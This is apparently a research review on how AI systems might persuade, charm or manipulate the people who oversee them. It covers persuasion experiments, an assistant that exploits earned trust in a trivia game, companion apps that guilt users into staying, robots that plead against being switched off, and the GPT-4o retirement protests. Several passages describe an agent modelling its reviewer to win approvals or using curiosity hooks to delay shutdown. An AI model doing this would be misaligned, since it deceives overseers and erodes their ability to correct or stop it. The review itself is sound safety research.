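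This resembles the situation of an approver who loses nothing by clicking "allow". It also fits the finding that people cooperated with an AI about as often as with a person when they gained nothing by betraying their partner. An obliging person is easier to persuade whether or not the persuader understands them. However, Moore and colleagues didn't tell participants whether their partner was a person or an AI, and an overseer usually knows which it is.

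A third experiment used people's real opinions. Here o3 won 43% of games when it had no information about the target and 94% when it could see the target's answers to a few relevant survey questions. However, the 94% comes from only 18 games. The researchers had excluded more than half of all the games they collected, mostly because the target's first choice didn't match their survey answers. With looser exclusion rules, the benefit of seeing the answers was no longer statistically significant.

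Even so, information about a person may matter more in this game than in a political conversation. The game requires different messages for different targets, and the survey answers show the persuader which facts to disclose. On a political issue, the same few facts may work best on nearly everyone, so knowing that someone is 45 and votes Labour would rarely change which ones a persuader should use.

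### Meeting the same person again

An agent that works with the same approver every day could learn much more about them than a model can in nine minutes. In *Learning to Lie*, Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) studied repeated contact, though over a single session. They wanted to know how much damage an AI assistant could do by learning how its teammates' trust changed and using this against them, partly to help others design defences.

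Seventy-five university students, in 25 teams of three, played 25 rounds of a trivia game with an AI assistant. In each round the players answered a question, saw the assistant's answer, discussed it, and divided "influence points" among themselves and the assistant. They then saw the correct answer, and the team scored the points it had given to whoever was right. In the first ten rounds the assistant was right 75% of the time. In the other 15 it tried to lower the team's score, using a model that predicted how its answers would affect the players' trust. For 12 teams this model came from psychological research on trust, and for 13 it was a neural network trained on data from the game.

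Average scores fell in both groups, but the fall was statistically significant only with the neural network (*p* < 0.01), not with the psychological model (*p* = 0.12). Musaffar and colleagues conclude that players reduced the assistant's influence as it made more mistakes, but only after it had done substantial harm.

It is hard to tell how much of this harm came from modelling trust. The researchers compared each team's later rounds with its first ten, and scores would probably have fallen with any assistant that began giving more wrong answers. Comparing the two attacks is more informative. Teams did significantly worse against the neural network than against the psychological model (*p* < 0.05), and the neural network also predicted the players' behaviour better. But the attacks differed in other ways, including how far ahead they planned. According to the abstract of a later version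 of *Learning to Lie*, the psychological model's predictions were nearly as accurate, which makes better prediction a less convincing explanation for the difference in harm.

The players also trusted the assistant mainly because it had usually been right, rather than because it was charming. That is a sensible reason to rely on an assistant until it starts working against them. The experiment therefore shows that a system can exploit trust it has earned through good work, but not whether it could exploit trust gained by being likeable.

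Modelling is likely to matter more for an overseer who deals with the same system repeatedly than it did in the political conversations, though this is an inference that Musaffar and colleagues' experiment only partly supports. Every approval or refusal is evidence about how that person decides, and past decisions probably predict future ones much better than age or personality scores do. For instance, an agent could learn that one reviewer reads every line that touches a payment system but skims anything described as a test.

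The agent can also use what it learns many times. Suppose, as an invented example, that the agent takes 20 requests to learn what sways a particular reviewer, and that this raises the chance of approval for doubtful requests from 60% to 65%. The agent gains nothing over the first 20 requests, but over the next 480 it can expect 24 extra approvals. A small advantage that hardly matters in one conversation can therefore matter over a year, if the agent keeps what it learned from one session to the next.

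How much an AI gains from modelling its overseer also depends on how often the overseer refuses. Users of Anthropic's coding agent refuse so few of its ordinary requests that even a perfect model of them could gain the agent little. They reject its plans far more often, so knowing the reviewer could help the agent much more there. It could also help more with auditors, because they look for reasons to object.

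Players in the trivia game lost trust too slowly even though they saw the right answer after every round. Many overseers never learn that they approved something harmful, so they could take even longer to notice that a system had started working against them. Musaffar and colleagues consider their attack largely ineffective outside the laboratory because it also needed prompt and accurate information about who had been right. An agent trying to get approval has less of this problem, because the overseer's decision immediately shows whether it succeeded.

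## When AI persuades people, is rapport doing the work?

An AI system could persuade an overseer by being likeable, or by giving so many reasons that the overseer gives in. Each method would need a different defence. Training a model not to flatter people might help against the first, but it would do little against the second.

The most direct evidence is in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. AISI supported the work, and one reason the researchers give for doing it is that a misaligned AI system could use persuasion on the people who audit it.

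### Against debaters and canvassers

The first three experiments measured persuasion much as *The levers of political persuasion* had. People rated a policy proposal after a text conversation, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of a control group. This time the persuader was either an AI or a person, and the researchers didn't tell participants which. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

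They tried hard to find people who could beat the AI. They ran a tournament in which 1,154 online workers competed to change minds, and invited back roughly the best tenth. They recruited 56 debaters, four of them world champions, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They let the debaters choose the issues and paid them to research these in advance. They also hired 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations with the public. The best performer in each group won £1,000.

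| Human persuaders | Effect on ratings, in points | AI's lead, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The first two experiments involved 275 different human persuaders, and after allowing for chance, none of them came out ahead of the AI's average.

The canvassers' result is the most relevant to rapport, because getting on with strangers is a large part of their job. They did about as well as talented amateurs. But they normally work face to face, and much of their skill presumably depends on voice and expression, which text removes.

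### Slowing the AI down

The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took a minute and a half to do it, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. In their second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether this difference in length and speed explained the AI's lead.

The researchers first brought 43 of the debaters back for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have said in their place. They still finished 4.1 points behind the AI. The researchers then tested a version of the AI that had to keep its messages to about the debaters' length and wait about 92 seconds on average before each one. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

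Hackenburg and colleagues explain this by claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in one conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 claims and the restricted one about 12. Across 13 groups of persuaders, human and AI, differences in the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. When the researchers counted only accurate claims, the figure fell to 75%, so false claims seem to have helped too. Participants were bad at noticing false claims. Whether they felt that their partner had made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were false.

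Participants also rated their partners, which tests rapport more directly. They rated the restricted AI 11.8 points lower than the unrestricted one for the strength of its arguments, and about as much lower for how much they had learned. Ratings of feeling understood fell by 6.8 points and ratings of enjoyment by 6.4, but participants rated the restricted AI 7.5 points higher for seeming human. If rapport had been the main cause of persuasion, feeling understood should have fallen most, and the more humanlike partner might well have been more persuasive. The conversations between people also fit the view that rapport was not the main cause. In 71% of them, the human persuader reported relying more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on facts, and these conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones.

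### What the test leaves open

This is good evidence that volume matters more than warmth in a short conversation with a stranger, but weaker evidence that warmth doesn't matter at all.

One problem is that the restriction removed more than claims. A long, immediate reply that addresses everything someone has just said is probably one of the ways a model makes people feel understood, and ratings of feeling understood fell too. Participants gave the ratings after the conversation, so those who had changed their minds may also have rated everything about their partner more highly. The researchers raise the possibility that long, immediate messages may have worked by giving people less opportunity to think of objections. Tomaino found that people are reluctant to argue with an AI, but this cannot explain the lead if participants didn't know whether their partner was an AI.

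A second problem is that the debaters got more persuasion out of each claim than the restricted AI did. Coaching raised their output by about 1.6 claims per conversation, or 54%, which implies that they ended up making between four and five. The restricted AI made about 12 and only tied with them. In a statistical comparison in the paper that held the number of claims equal and included the restricted AI, human persuaders came out 1.4 points ahead of the AI, though a gap of that size could be due to chance (*p* = 0.07). The debaters may simply have picked better arguments. They may also have had some personal quality that the AI lacked, possibly rapport.

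Hackenburg and colleagues told every AI persuader in these three experiments to persuade people with information, because that had worked best in *The levers of political persuasion*. None was told to use charm, so the experiments can't show how persuasive charm would have been.

The partners were also strangers. Fourteen minutes is long enough to build some closeness, as the German experiment with prepared answers showed, but not a working relationship. The researchers acknowledge that their results may not apply to persuaders people already know and trust.

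### Liking an AI more without being moved more

Two other studies separate what people think of an AI from what it gets them to believe or do. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans each discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. Participants rated the model as more collaborative when it argued for the conspiracy, and came away trusting AI more. But it was not consistently more persuasive, and large changes of belief were more common when it argued against. When the researchers told the model to give only accurate information, it became much less effective at promoting conspiracies. The instruction may also have made the model less agreeable, but its more obvious effect was to take away the model's most persuasive claims.

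The other study, *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some discussed it first with ChatGPT, some with another participant and some with nobody. People who talked to ChatGPT knew it was an AI and still rated it much more trustworthy and convincing than others rated their human advisers. Both differences were large, at about 0.9 standard deviations (a measure of how widely ratings vary from person to person). Average donations were £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and these differences could be due to chance.

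An overseer can therefore think highly of an AI adviser without acting any differently. In this case, that may be because ChatGPT had no instruction to push people either way, and when it suggested an amount, it was nearly the same as the human advisers' (£36.70 against £35.90). Maier and colleagues show that trust doesn't change decisions by itself, but their experiment can't show what happens when a trusted adviser tries to steer people.

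### From opinions to actions

Most persuasion experiments measure opinions, but an overseer who approves a request is taking an action. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. In two experiments with 14,779 adults in the UK, AI models tried to persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing required participants to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. Compared with a neutral conversation, a persuasive conversation with the AI raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

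Claim density did not explain these results. Across the 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment, changes of opinion were almost uncorrelated with signing (0.05). How much participants felt they had learned correlated strongly with changes of opinion (0.87) but not with signing (−0.15). In the second experiment, telling the model to supply information about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points.

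The most effective strategy let the model freely combine all the others, and raised signing by 23.7 points. Helping people plan exactly when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and moving them from a small commitment to a larger one raised it by 20.6. Appealing to people's emotions, the closest of the eight strategies to rapport, was less effective than these three. No strategy consisted of building rapport or doing the person a favour, so the petition results don't show that warmth persuades people when information doesn't. The study also compared only 15 conditions and then eight, so it could have missed a moderate link between changing people's minds and getting them to sign.

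The AI changed opinions mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, but it produced signatures mainly among people who did. An approver who thinks an agent's work has been fine so far is more like a supporter than an opponent, and may need only a nudge to click "allow". Getting agreement in small steps also resembles an ordinary session with a coding agent, where harmless requests usually come before risky ones, whether or not the order is deliberate. Both comparisons are analogies, since nobody in these experiments was overseeing an AI.

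The donation experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans* followed on from the petitions. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The researchers told Claude to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, which are more about the act than the cause. Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with a neutral conversation, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

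The case for rapport is stronger here. Participants rated Claude as more empathetic, more enjoyable to talk to and better at arguing than the canvassers. They also rated it higher on all seven psychological mechanisms the researchers asked about, with the largest gap for help in planning how to act. The study did not test a version of Claude restricted to human length and speed, so it cannot show how much length and speed each contributed. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the uniformly high ratings may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, objects that the paper overstates the result, because decisions about fractions of a pound may be a poor guide to larger donations. They may also be a poor guide to oversight decisions, many of which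 put far more than a pound at risk.

Most of the effect on opinions wore off. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, between five and ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, participants received a second £1 about four and a half months later, and the study did not detect any increase in giving over the control group, whoever had talked to them.

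This is more reassuring for some jobs than for others. An auditor who interviews a model in March and writes the report in June has time for the influence to fade. But an approver's decision takes effect immediately, and later second thoughts won't restore deleted files.

### Does a model need tactics?

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 participants imagined facing a decision, such as which fitness tracker to choose or how to deal with a quarrel with a friend. They rated four options, one good and three harmful in some way, discussed them with GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again. One version of GPT-4o was set up only to help. A second had a hidden incentive to steer people towards a particular harmful option. A third had the same incentive and a list of established psychological tactics, including charm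 and guilt trips.

The list of tactics made no clear difference overall. In the emotional scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in 12.8% of cases with the helpful version, 42.3% with the hidden incentive alone, and 41.5% with the incentive and the tactics. In the financial scenarios, they switched in around 60% of cases with either manipulative version and roughly a third with the helpful one.

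The second version could use charm too, so this result doesn't show that charm adds nothing. Sabour and colleagues had given it each participant's personality traits and instructed it to consider their emotions and vulnerabilities before replying. The comparison therefore shows that a model with an incentive doesn't need instruction in tactics. Measuring what charm contributes would require forbidding it in one group, which this study didn't do.

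The list did have one visible effect in the financial scenarios, where 28.9% of people who talked to the version with explicit tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13.2% for the version with only the incentive. Applying tactics from a list may make a persuader easier to detect. Most participants still found both versions helpful. However, the scenarios were imaginary and the choices had no real consequences, so participants had little reason to defend their first choice.

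### The argument over real-world effects

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for effects of AI persuasion in the 2026 US midterm elections and in foreign influence operations and found almost none, though one might expect to see them by now if AI systems persuade better than champion debaters. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of this, but polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. The influence operations described in OpenAI's first report on the subject reached hardly anyone, and some had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts.

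The election result is weak evidence, since polls can be wrong for many reasons and an advertisement made with AI is not a conversation with an AI. Figures from a campaign that used chatbots to canvass voters by text message are more useful. Only 1.7% of the people it targeted replied, but between 10% and 20% of those who did stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. This suggests that the chatbots' main difficulty was getting people to start, though staying in a conversation doesn't show that someone was persuaded. Tadepalli draws the same conclusion about the experiments, whose participants had volunteered their attention.

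Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also thinks attention is the bottleneck. Simon cites an estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 by traditional methods. Running the model costs very little, so a saving of only a quarter to a half suggests that most of the money is spent on reaching people.

In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, Linch (2026) estimates that mid-2026 models rank between professionals and the best humans at persuasion in laboratory settings, but between an average person and a professional in the real world. One reason for the lower real-world estimate is that industries that depend on persuasion haven't adopted AI unusually fast. This estimate doesn't conflict with the experiments because it covers far more than debate, including long relationships and building political movements.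 Linch is still more worried than Tadepalli or Simon, and thinks AI could soon exceed the best humans at this broader kind of influence.

At least one case suggests that AI can persuade people outside the laboratory. Researchers from Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to change them. According to Linch, the accounts were more successful than about 98% of the forum's human users. They also used false identities, including that of a trauma counsellor, to gain trust and sympathy in a way no ethics board would allow in a normal experiment. But people posting on the forum had invited others to argue with them, so this audience too had chosen to listen.

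Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested the question directly in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot with web search and the other usual features, and 3,160 Americans spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Another group used the ordinary chatbot for those weeks, then had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject with a chatbot inside the final survey.

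The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. When the researchers treated one of their questions as a hypothetical vote, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

Much of the gap arose because people rarely encountered the covert argument. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it do so, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to create openings. But Velez and colleagues estimate that even among people who did encounter the argument, the effect was 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect. A typical covert conversation contained 54 words in sentences that named basic income, compared with 212 in the open one.

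People had used the covert chatbot for weeks, and their trust in it had risen slightly during the first month, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. Participants who trusted it before the covert arguments began moved further than those who didn't (0.060 standard deviations against 0.021), but that difference could easily be chance. A familiar assistant making passing remarks was much less persuasive than a sustained argument from a chatbot in a survey. This is consistent with the amount of argument mattering more than familiarity, though nobody tested the two at the same length. People who received the covert arguments were also slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it.

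### People whose job is to read it

The reassuring part of this evidence depends on people being free not to listen. A voter can ignore a text message, and a user can ask about dinner instead of basic income or switch to another chatbot. An overseer is much less free to do this, because their job is to read what the agent writes. The agent also doesn't have to wait for the relevant subject to come up, because its approval request is about the decision it needs.

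An auditor who interviews a model most resembles the laboratory participants. Both are paid to hold a long text conversation and take in the answers, so the laboratory figures are a better guide to an auditor's exposure than the field figures. The laboratory figures may still overstate the effect, because an auditor expects to be misled, can check claims against logs, and has a professional reason to refuse. People in these experiments had nothing to check claims against and lost little by agreeing.

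Approvers are in between. They have to respond to every request, but many spend only a moment on each, and they can't be persuaded by 37 claims they don't read. A long justification is more likely to influence them when an agent presents a whole plan, which they do seem to read, judging by how often they reject one.

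## What does longer contact add?

Most of the persuasion experiments paired people with a partner they had never met and would not meet again. Velez and colleagues followed people for weeks, but they varied what their chatbot argued, not how warm it was. An overseer may work with the same AI system every weekday for a year. That much contact could make a friendly system more influential, which is evidently what con artists expect when they spend weeks befriending a target. It could also make the system's friendliness less effective.

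### Setting the dose

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran the most careful test, in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They varied how relationship-seeking a model was while keeping everything else about it as constant as they could. A relationship-seeking model invites people to treat it as a social partner, for example by claiming feelings or telling users about itself.

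The researchers set the model's manner with a steering vector because users can talk a model out of written instructions. When simulated users asked for a different manner partway through, models with written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, compared with less than a quarter of a point for models with the steering vector.

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents the text as long lists of numbers, called activations. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add to the activations at one layer. If *h* stands for the original activations and *v* for the vector, the next layer receives

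*h* + *λv*,

where *λ* is the dose. At *λ* = 0 the model behaves as usual. A positive dose makes it more relationship-seeking, and a negative dose makes it colder and more formal.

Kirk and colleagues trained *v* on about 16,000 examples, each containing a prompt, a relationship-seeking reply and a distant reply. Training adjusted *v* so that adding it made the relationship-seeking reply more likely and the distant one less likely, while subtracting it did the reverse. They then applied *v* to Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, at doses of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. In a preliminary study with 297 people, ratings of how relationship-seeking the model seemed rose steadily with the dose, and its replies stayed coherent.

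The vector also changed the model's sycophancy, its tendency to agree with or flatter people at the expense of accuracy. Scores on sycophancy tests rose from 36.9% at a dose of −1.5 to 88.6% at a dose of 1.5. The main trial used a slightly narrower range of doses, but its warmer versions were probably also more sycophantic, so it can't separate the effects of warmth from those of sycophancy.

Ordinary models already fall on the warm side of this range. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and the median model from 2025 matched a dose of 0.28.

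### Four weeks with the same model

The main trial recruited 2,028 UK adults, of whom 1,996 had at least one conversation. They talked to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person a dose, a subject (personal wellbeing or UK policy), and a model with or without memory of their earlier chats. A separate group of 1,506 people had one session and then no contact for a month.

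The table shows how far average scores for the relationship-seeking versions (positive doses) exceeded those for the relationship-avoiding ones (negative doses).

| Measure, on a 100-point scale | Difference, in points |
| --- | --- |
| Seeing the AI as a friend more than a tool | 14.5 |
| Feeling that AI seems conscious | 11.0 |
| Feeling understood by the AI | 10.3 |
| Finding it engaging | 7.4 |
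| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | 6.0 |
| Expecting to seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 |
| Liking it | 5.4 |
| Believing that AI really is conscious | 4.9 |
| Relying on it | 2.7 |
| Feeling comfortable sharing personal thoughts | 2.5 |
| Finding it helpful | 0.2 (could be chance) |

The appeal of the relationship-seeking versions faded quickly. People found them 11 points more engaging than the others in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. The gap narrowed because people tired a little of the relationship-seeking versions and also grew to like the others more. Developers who train models on ratings of single conversations will therefore tend to overestimate how much warmth people want.

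Attachment, a bond shown by reliance on a partner and distress at losing it, lasted better. Sadness at the end of each week's conversations grew by about two points a week across all versions, and slightly faster with the relationship-seeking ones, but people felt less understood as the weeks went on. Kirk and colleagues describe this as "wanting" that outlasts "liking", and compare it with the early stages of dependence. That comparison seems a little strong, because average sadness stayed below the midpoint of the scale and rose mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose access anyway.

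People found the AI most appealing and grew most attached to it when it was moderately relationship-seeking. An overseer who watches for effusive behaviour could therefore miss the moderate behaviour that has the strongest effect. The trial found no benefit to emotional or social health in questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social connection.

Memory of past chats did not affect how likeable, engaging or helpful people found the model, or their health. People did see the model with memory as slightly more like a friend (by 3 points). This is similar to the small gain from personalisation in *The levers of political persuasion*. But the model used its memory only to make conversation, not to learn how someone makes decisions.

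People who discussed personal matters with the model relied on it 8.6 points more than those who discussed policy, about three times the effect of a relationship-seeking manner. Most overseers talk to an AI system about work, so they are probably closer to the policy group.

At the end of each study, the researchers told participants that the servers would be shut down. Participants could say goodbye to their AI or finish immediately, and saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay. After a month of daily use, 44% chose to say goodbye, compared with 28% after a single session. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies, but they recruited both groups from the same pool, so longer contact is a plausible explanation for the difference.

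On average, the goodbye rate did not differ reliably between warm, relationship-seeking versions and cold ones (*p* = 0.389). It was highest for moderately relationship-seeking versions, but it was also high for the coldest one. Kirk and colleagues suggest that some people were curious how a cold machine would respond to a goodbye. Among those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

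Researchers from MIT and OpenAI ran another four-week trial, with 981 people and more than 300,000 messages. They varied whether the chatbot used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and whether the conversations were personal, impersonal or open-ended. None of this had a significant effect on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on these outcomes, but that may be because people who were already struggling used it more.

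The two trials conflict less than they seem to. Both found that a more engaging manner did not reduce loneliness. Their results on attachment differ, but this may be because one tested an engaging voice and the other tested a model that claims feelings and lived experience. Kirk and colleagues also had twice as many participants, so they could detect a smaller effect.

Neither result shows that attachment changes decisions. Kirk and colleagues did collect evidence on this. Each week, participants talked with the model about a moral dilemma and about whether to give part of a £5 bonus to charity. Those results, which would be more useful here than any of the ratings, have been kept for a separate paper.

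The appeal fades with longer contact, which is mildly reassuring for someone approving an agent's routine requests. But the sadness people feel when contact ends grows, and that matters more to someone deciding whether to end it.

### When people try to leave

Users of companion apps, which offer an AI friend or partner, make a minor version of that decision whenever they log off. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six of these apps respond to a goodbye. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges and then said goodbye, and the researchers coded the app's reply.

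In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies used emotional manipulation, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. Some replies made users feel guilty for leaving early, some implied that leaving would hurt the companion, and others hinted at something the user would miss. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, produced no such replies, so companion apps don't have to use them. The audit can't show whether anyone at the other companies planned these replies or the models learned them in training.

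De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the replies worked. In one experiment, 1,161 people talked to a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and said goodbye. After a neutral reply, they stayed for another 16 seconds on average. When Jessie said there was "one more thing" to tell them, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 more messages. When Jessie claimed to exist only for them and begged them not to leave, they stayed for 42 seconds and sent 0.9.

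Guilt didn't explain any of these effects. Curiosity explained why people stayed after the hint, and anger explained some of the extra messages after all five manipulative replies. Politeness seems to have contributed too. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued and found courteous responses in about 43%, even though three-quarters of the people repeated that they were leaving.

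Rapport doesn't seem to have been necessary for the hint to work. In another experiment, with 1,160 people, it worked equally well after 5 and 15 minutes of conversation. Ten minutes is a small difference compared with the length of most relationships, though, and De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that appeals to guilt might work better after a longer or more intimate relationship.

The hint also caused the least resentment. When other people read these exchanges and imagined receiving them, the needy plea raised their intention to stop using the app from 46 to 70 on a 100-point scale, while the hint left it almost unchanged at 43.

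An agent that begs to keep running may therefore just annoy its overseer, while one that mentions something odd in the logs could gain some time. Curiosity is hard to treat as a weakness, because the agent might really have found a problem and the overseer would often be right to listen. In the experiment, curiosity gained the agent about 80 seconds, which is harmless in a chat but could matter if an agent is deleting a database.

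### Switching off a robot

Robot experiments come closer to an oversight decision. In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) had 85 people, nearly all students, spend about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot. An experimenter in another room secretly controlled what it said. The robot joked and talked about itself with some participants and kept strictly to the task with others. The experimenter then told participants over a loudspeaker that they could switch the robot off if they liked. For about half of them, the robot begged them not to and said it was scared.

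Of the 43 people who heard the objection, 13 left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who didn't hear it. People liked the friendly robot more, and those who liked the robot more tended to feel more stress after the decision, but friendliness had no significant effect on whether they left it on. Each combination of manner and objection had only about 20 people, though, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of friendliness.

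Among people who switched off a robot that objected, those who had dealt with the task-focused version hesitated longer, averaging 14 seconds compared with 6 for the others. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the robot's emotional plea clashed with the impression these people had formed of it. If so, an overseer might pause longer over a plea from a dry coding agent than over one from a chatty assistant.

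The 30% who left the robot on are weak evidence about what an overseer would do. Some felt sorry for it or didn't want to act against its will. Others were curious about what it would do next, were worried about handling it wrongly, or pointed out that they had a choice. Leaving it on also did no harm, and the experimenter had given them no reason to switch it off.

Firm instructions seem to have a stronger effect than sympathy. Horstmann and colleagues describe an experiment in which Bartneck and others repeated Stanley Milgram's obedience studies with a robot as the supposed victim of electric shocks. Every participant went up to the maximum voltage, despite feeling uneasy and showing compassion for the robot. However, an experimenter was urging them on, and an overseer may have to decide alone.

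People's attitudes also matter. According to *It was Tragic* (Oberlender and Erel, 2025), a 2024 study by Őrsi and colleagues found that people with positive attitudes towards robots were more likely to grant a robot's request to stay switched on. Companies that choose overseers for their enthusiasm about AI may therefore be choosing people who are more likely to grant such requests.

Switching off a machine can feel unpleasant even if it never objects. Oberlender and Erel had 40 students sort screws for about two minutes beside an industrial robot arm, which moved as if it were following their work. When the students switched it off, either all its motors stopped at once, as usual, or it slowly folded inwards first. Most described the arm as if it had died after the sudden stop, but said it had gone to sleep after the slow one. Designers may therefore be able to make shutdown easier for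 an overseer by changing how the shutdown looks. However, the researchers asked everyone to switch the arm off and didn't test whether the slower movement would make people more willing to do so.

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of Horstmann and colleagues' experiment with a language model in place of the robot. A chatbot's pleas might be weaker because it lacks the robot's small body and frightened voice. But it can argue about the particular decision, for example by pointing out that shutdown would ruin six hours of somebody's work. A useful repeat would give participants a good reason to switch the system off, with bad consequences if they left it running. It should also compare an emotional plea with a neutral message of the same length, since any unexpected message might make people hesitate.

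### The protests over GPT-4o

The best-known campaign to save a language model didn't depend on pleas from the model. GPT-4o had a reputation for pleasing people, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025 when it launched GPT-5. Users protested, and the company reversed its decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. The model returned for paying subscribers.

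In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that some of these subscribers had wanted more time to move work such as creative ideation to a new model and had preferred GPT-4o's style and warmth. It announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, since only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that some users responded by building their own versions. This time OpenAI went ahead with the retirement, although software developers could still use the model, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

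Many of the protesters described a personal loss. One Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) said the model had been "like a friend of my heart" and that they had cried all morning. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests that the protest was an expression of grief rather than a rational judgement about lost capability. It also reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal, which would make attachment a safety problem in itself.

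Grief was only part of users' reaction to losing GPT-4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts and found signs of a personal bond in about 27%. About 13% showed practical dependence, such as work built around the model, while 6% showed both and roughly two-thirds showed neither. Some users objected to losing the choice of model. One wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) examined a larger set of about 57,000 posts and found that 15% were about people's experiences with GPT-4o, and about as many were about OpenAI's response and whether users could trust the company.

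This was a dispute about a product, and OpenAI had a commercial reason to give in to paying customers. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the model organised the campaign. But the dispute shows how attachment could affect oversight even if the person in charge feels none. If enough customers are attached to a model, they can pressure the company that has to switch it off.

The final retirement is more reassuring, since it went ahead despite the protests. But by then OpenAI had spent six months moving users to newer models, and it says it had improved those models' personality and added controls for warmth in response to users' feedback. A company that had to withdraw a model because it was dangerous couldn't wait for nearly all its users to switch first.

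### Does the sympathy deserve weight?

People disagree about whether an overseer who sympathizes with an AI system is making a mistake. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and later led Microsoft's AI division, argued in the 2025 essay *Seemingly conscious AI is coming* that developers will soon be able to build systems that seem conscious but aren't. He expects people to campaign for the rights of such systems, and wants developers to avoid building AI that seems conscious. On this view, someone who sympathizes with a chatbot is misapplying an instinct that works well with people and animals.

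In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), the philosophers Robert Long and Jeff Sebo and several colleagues argued that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon have interests that matter morally, and that companies should start assessing their models for signs of this. If they are right, training overseers to feel nothing could lead people to ignore a real harm.

Kirk and colleagues' trial supports part of Suleyman's argument. Every participant talked to the same underlying model, with the vector added at different strengths. After a month, people who had used the relationship-seeking versions were more inclined to believe that AI is conscious, an effect that did not appear after a single session. The vector presumably did not make the model any more conscious, so the manner of its replies had changed people's beliefs without giving them better evidence. The shift was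 only about five points, and most participants still thought AI was not conscious.

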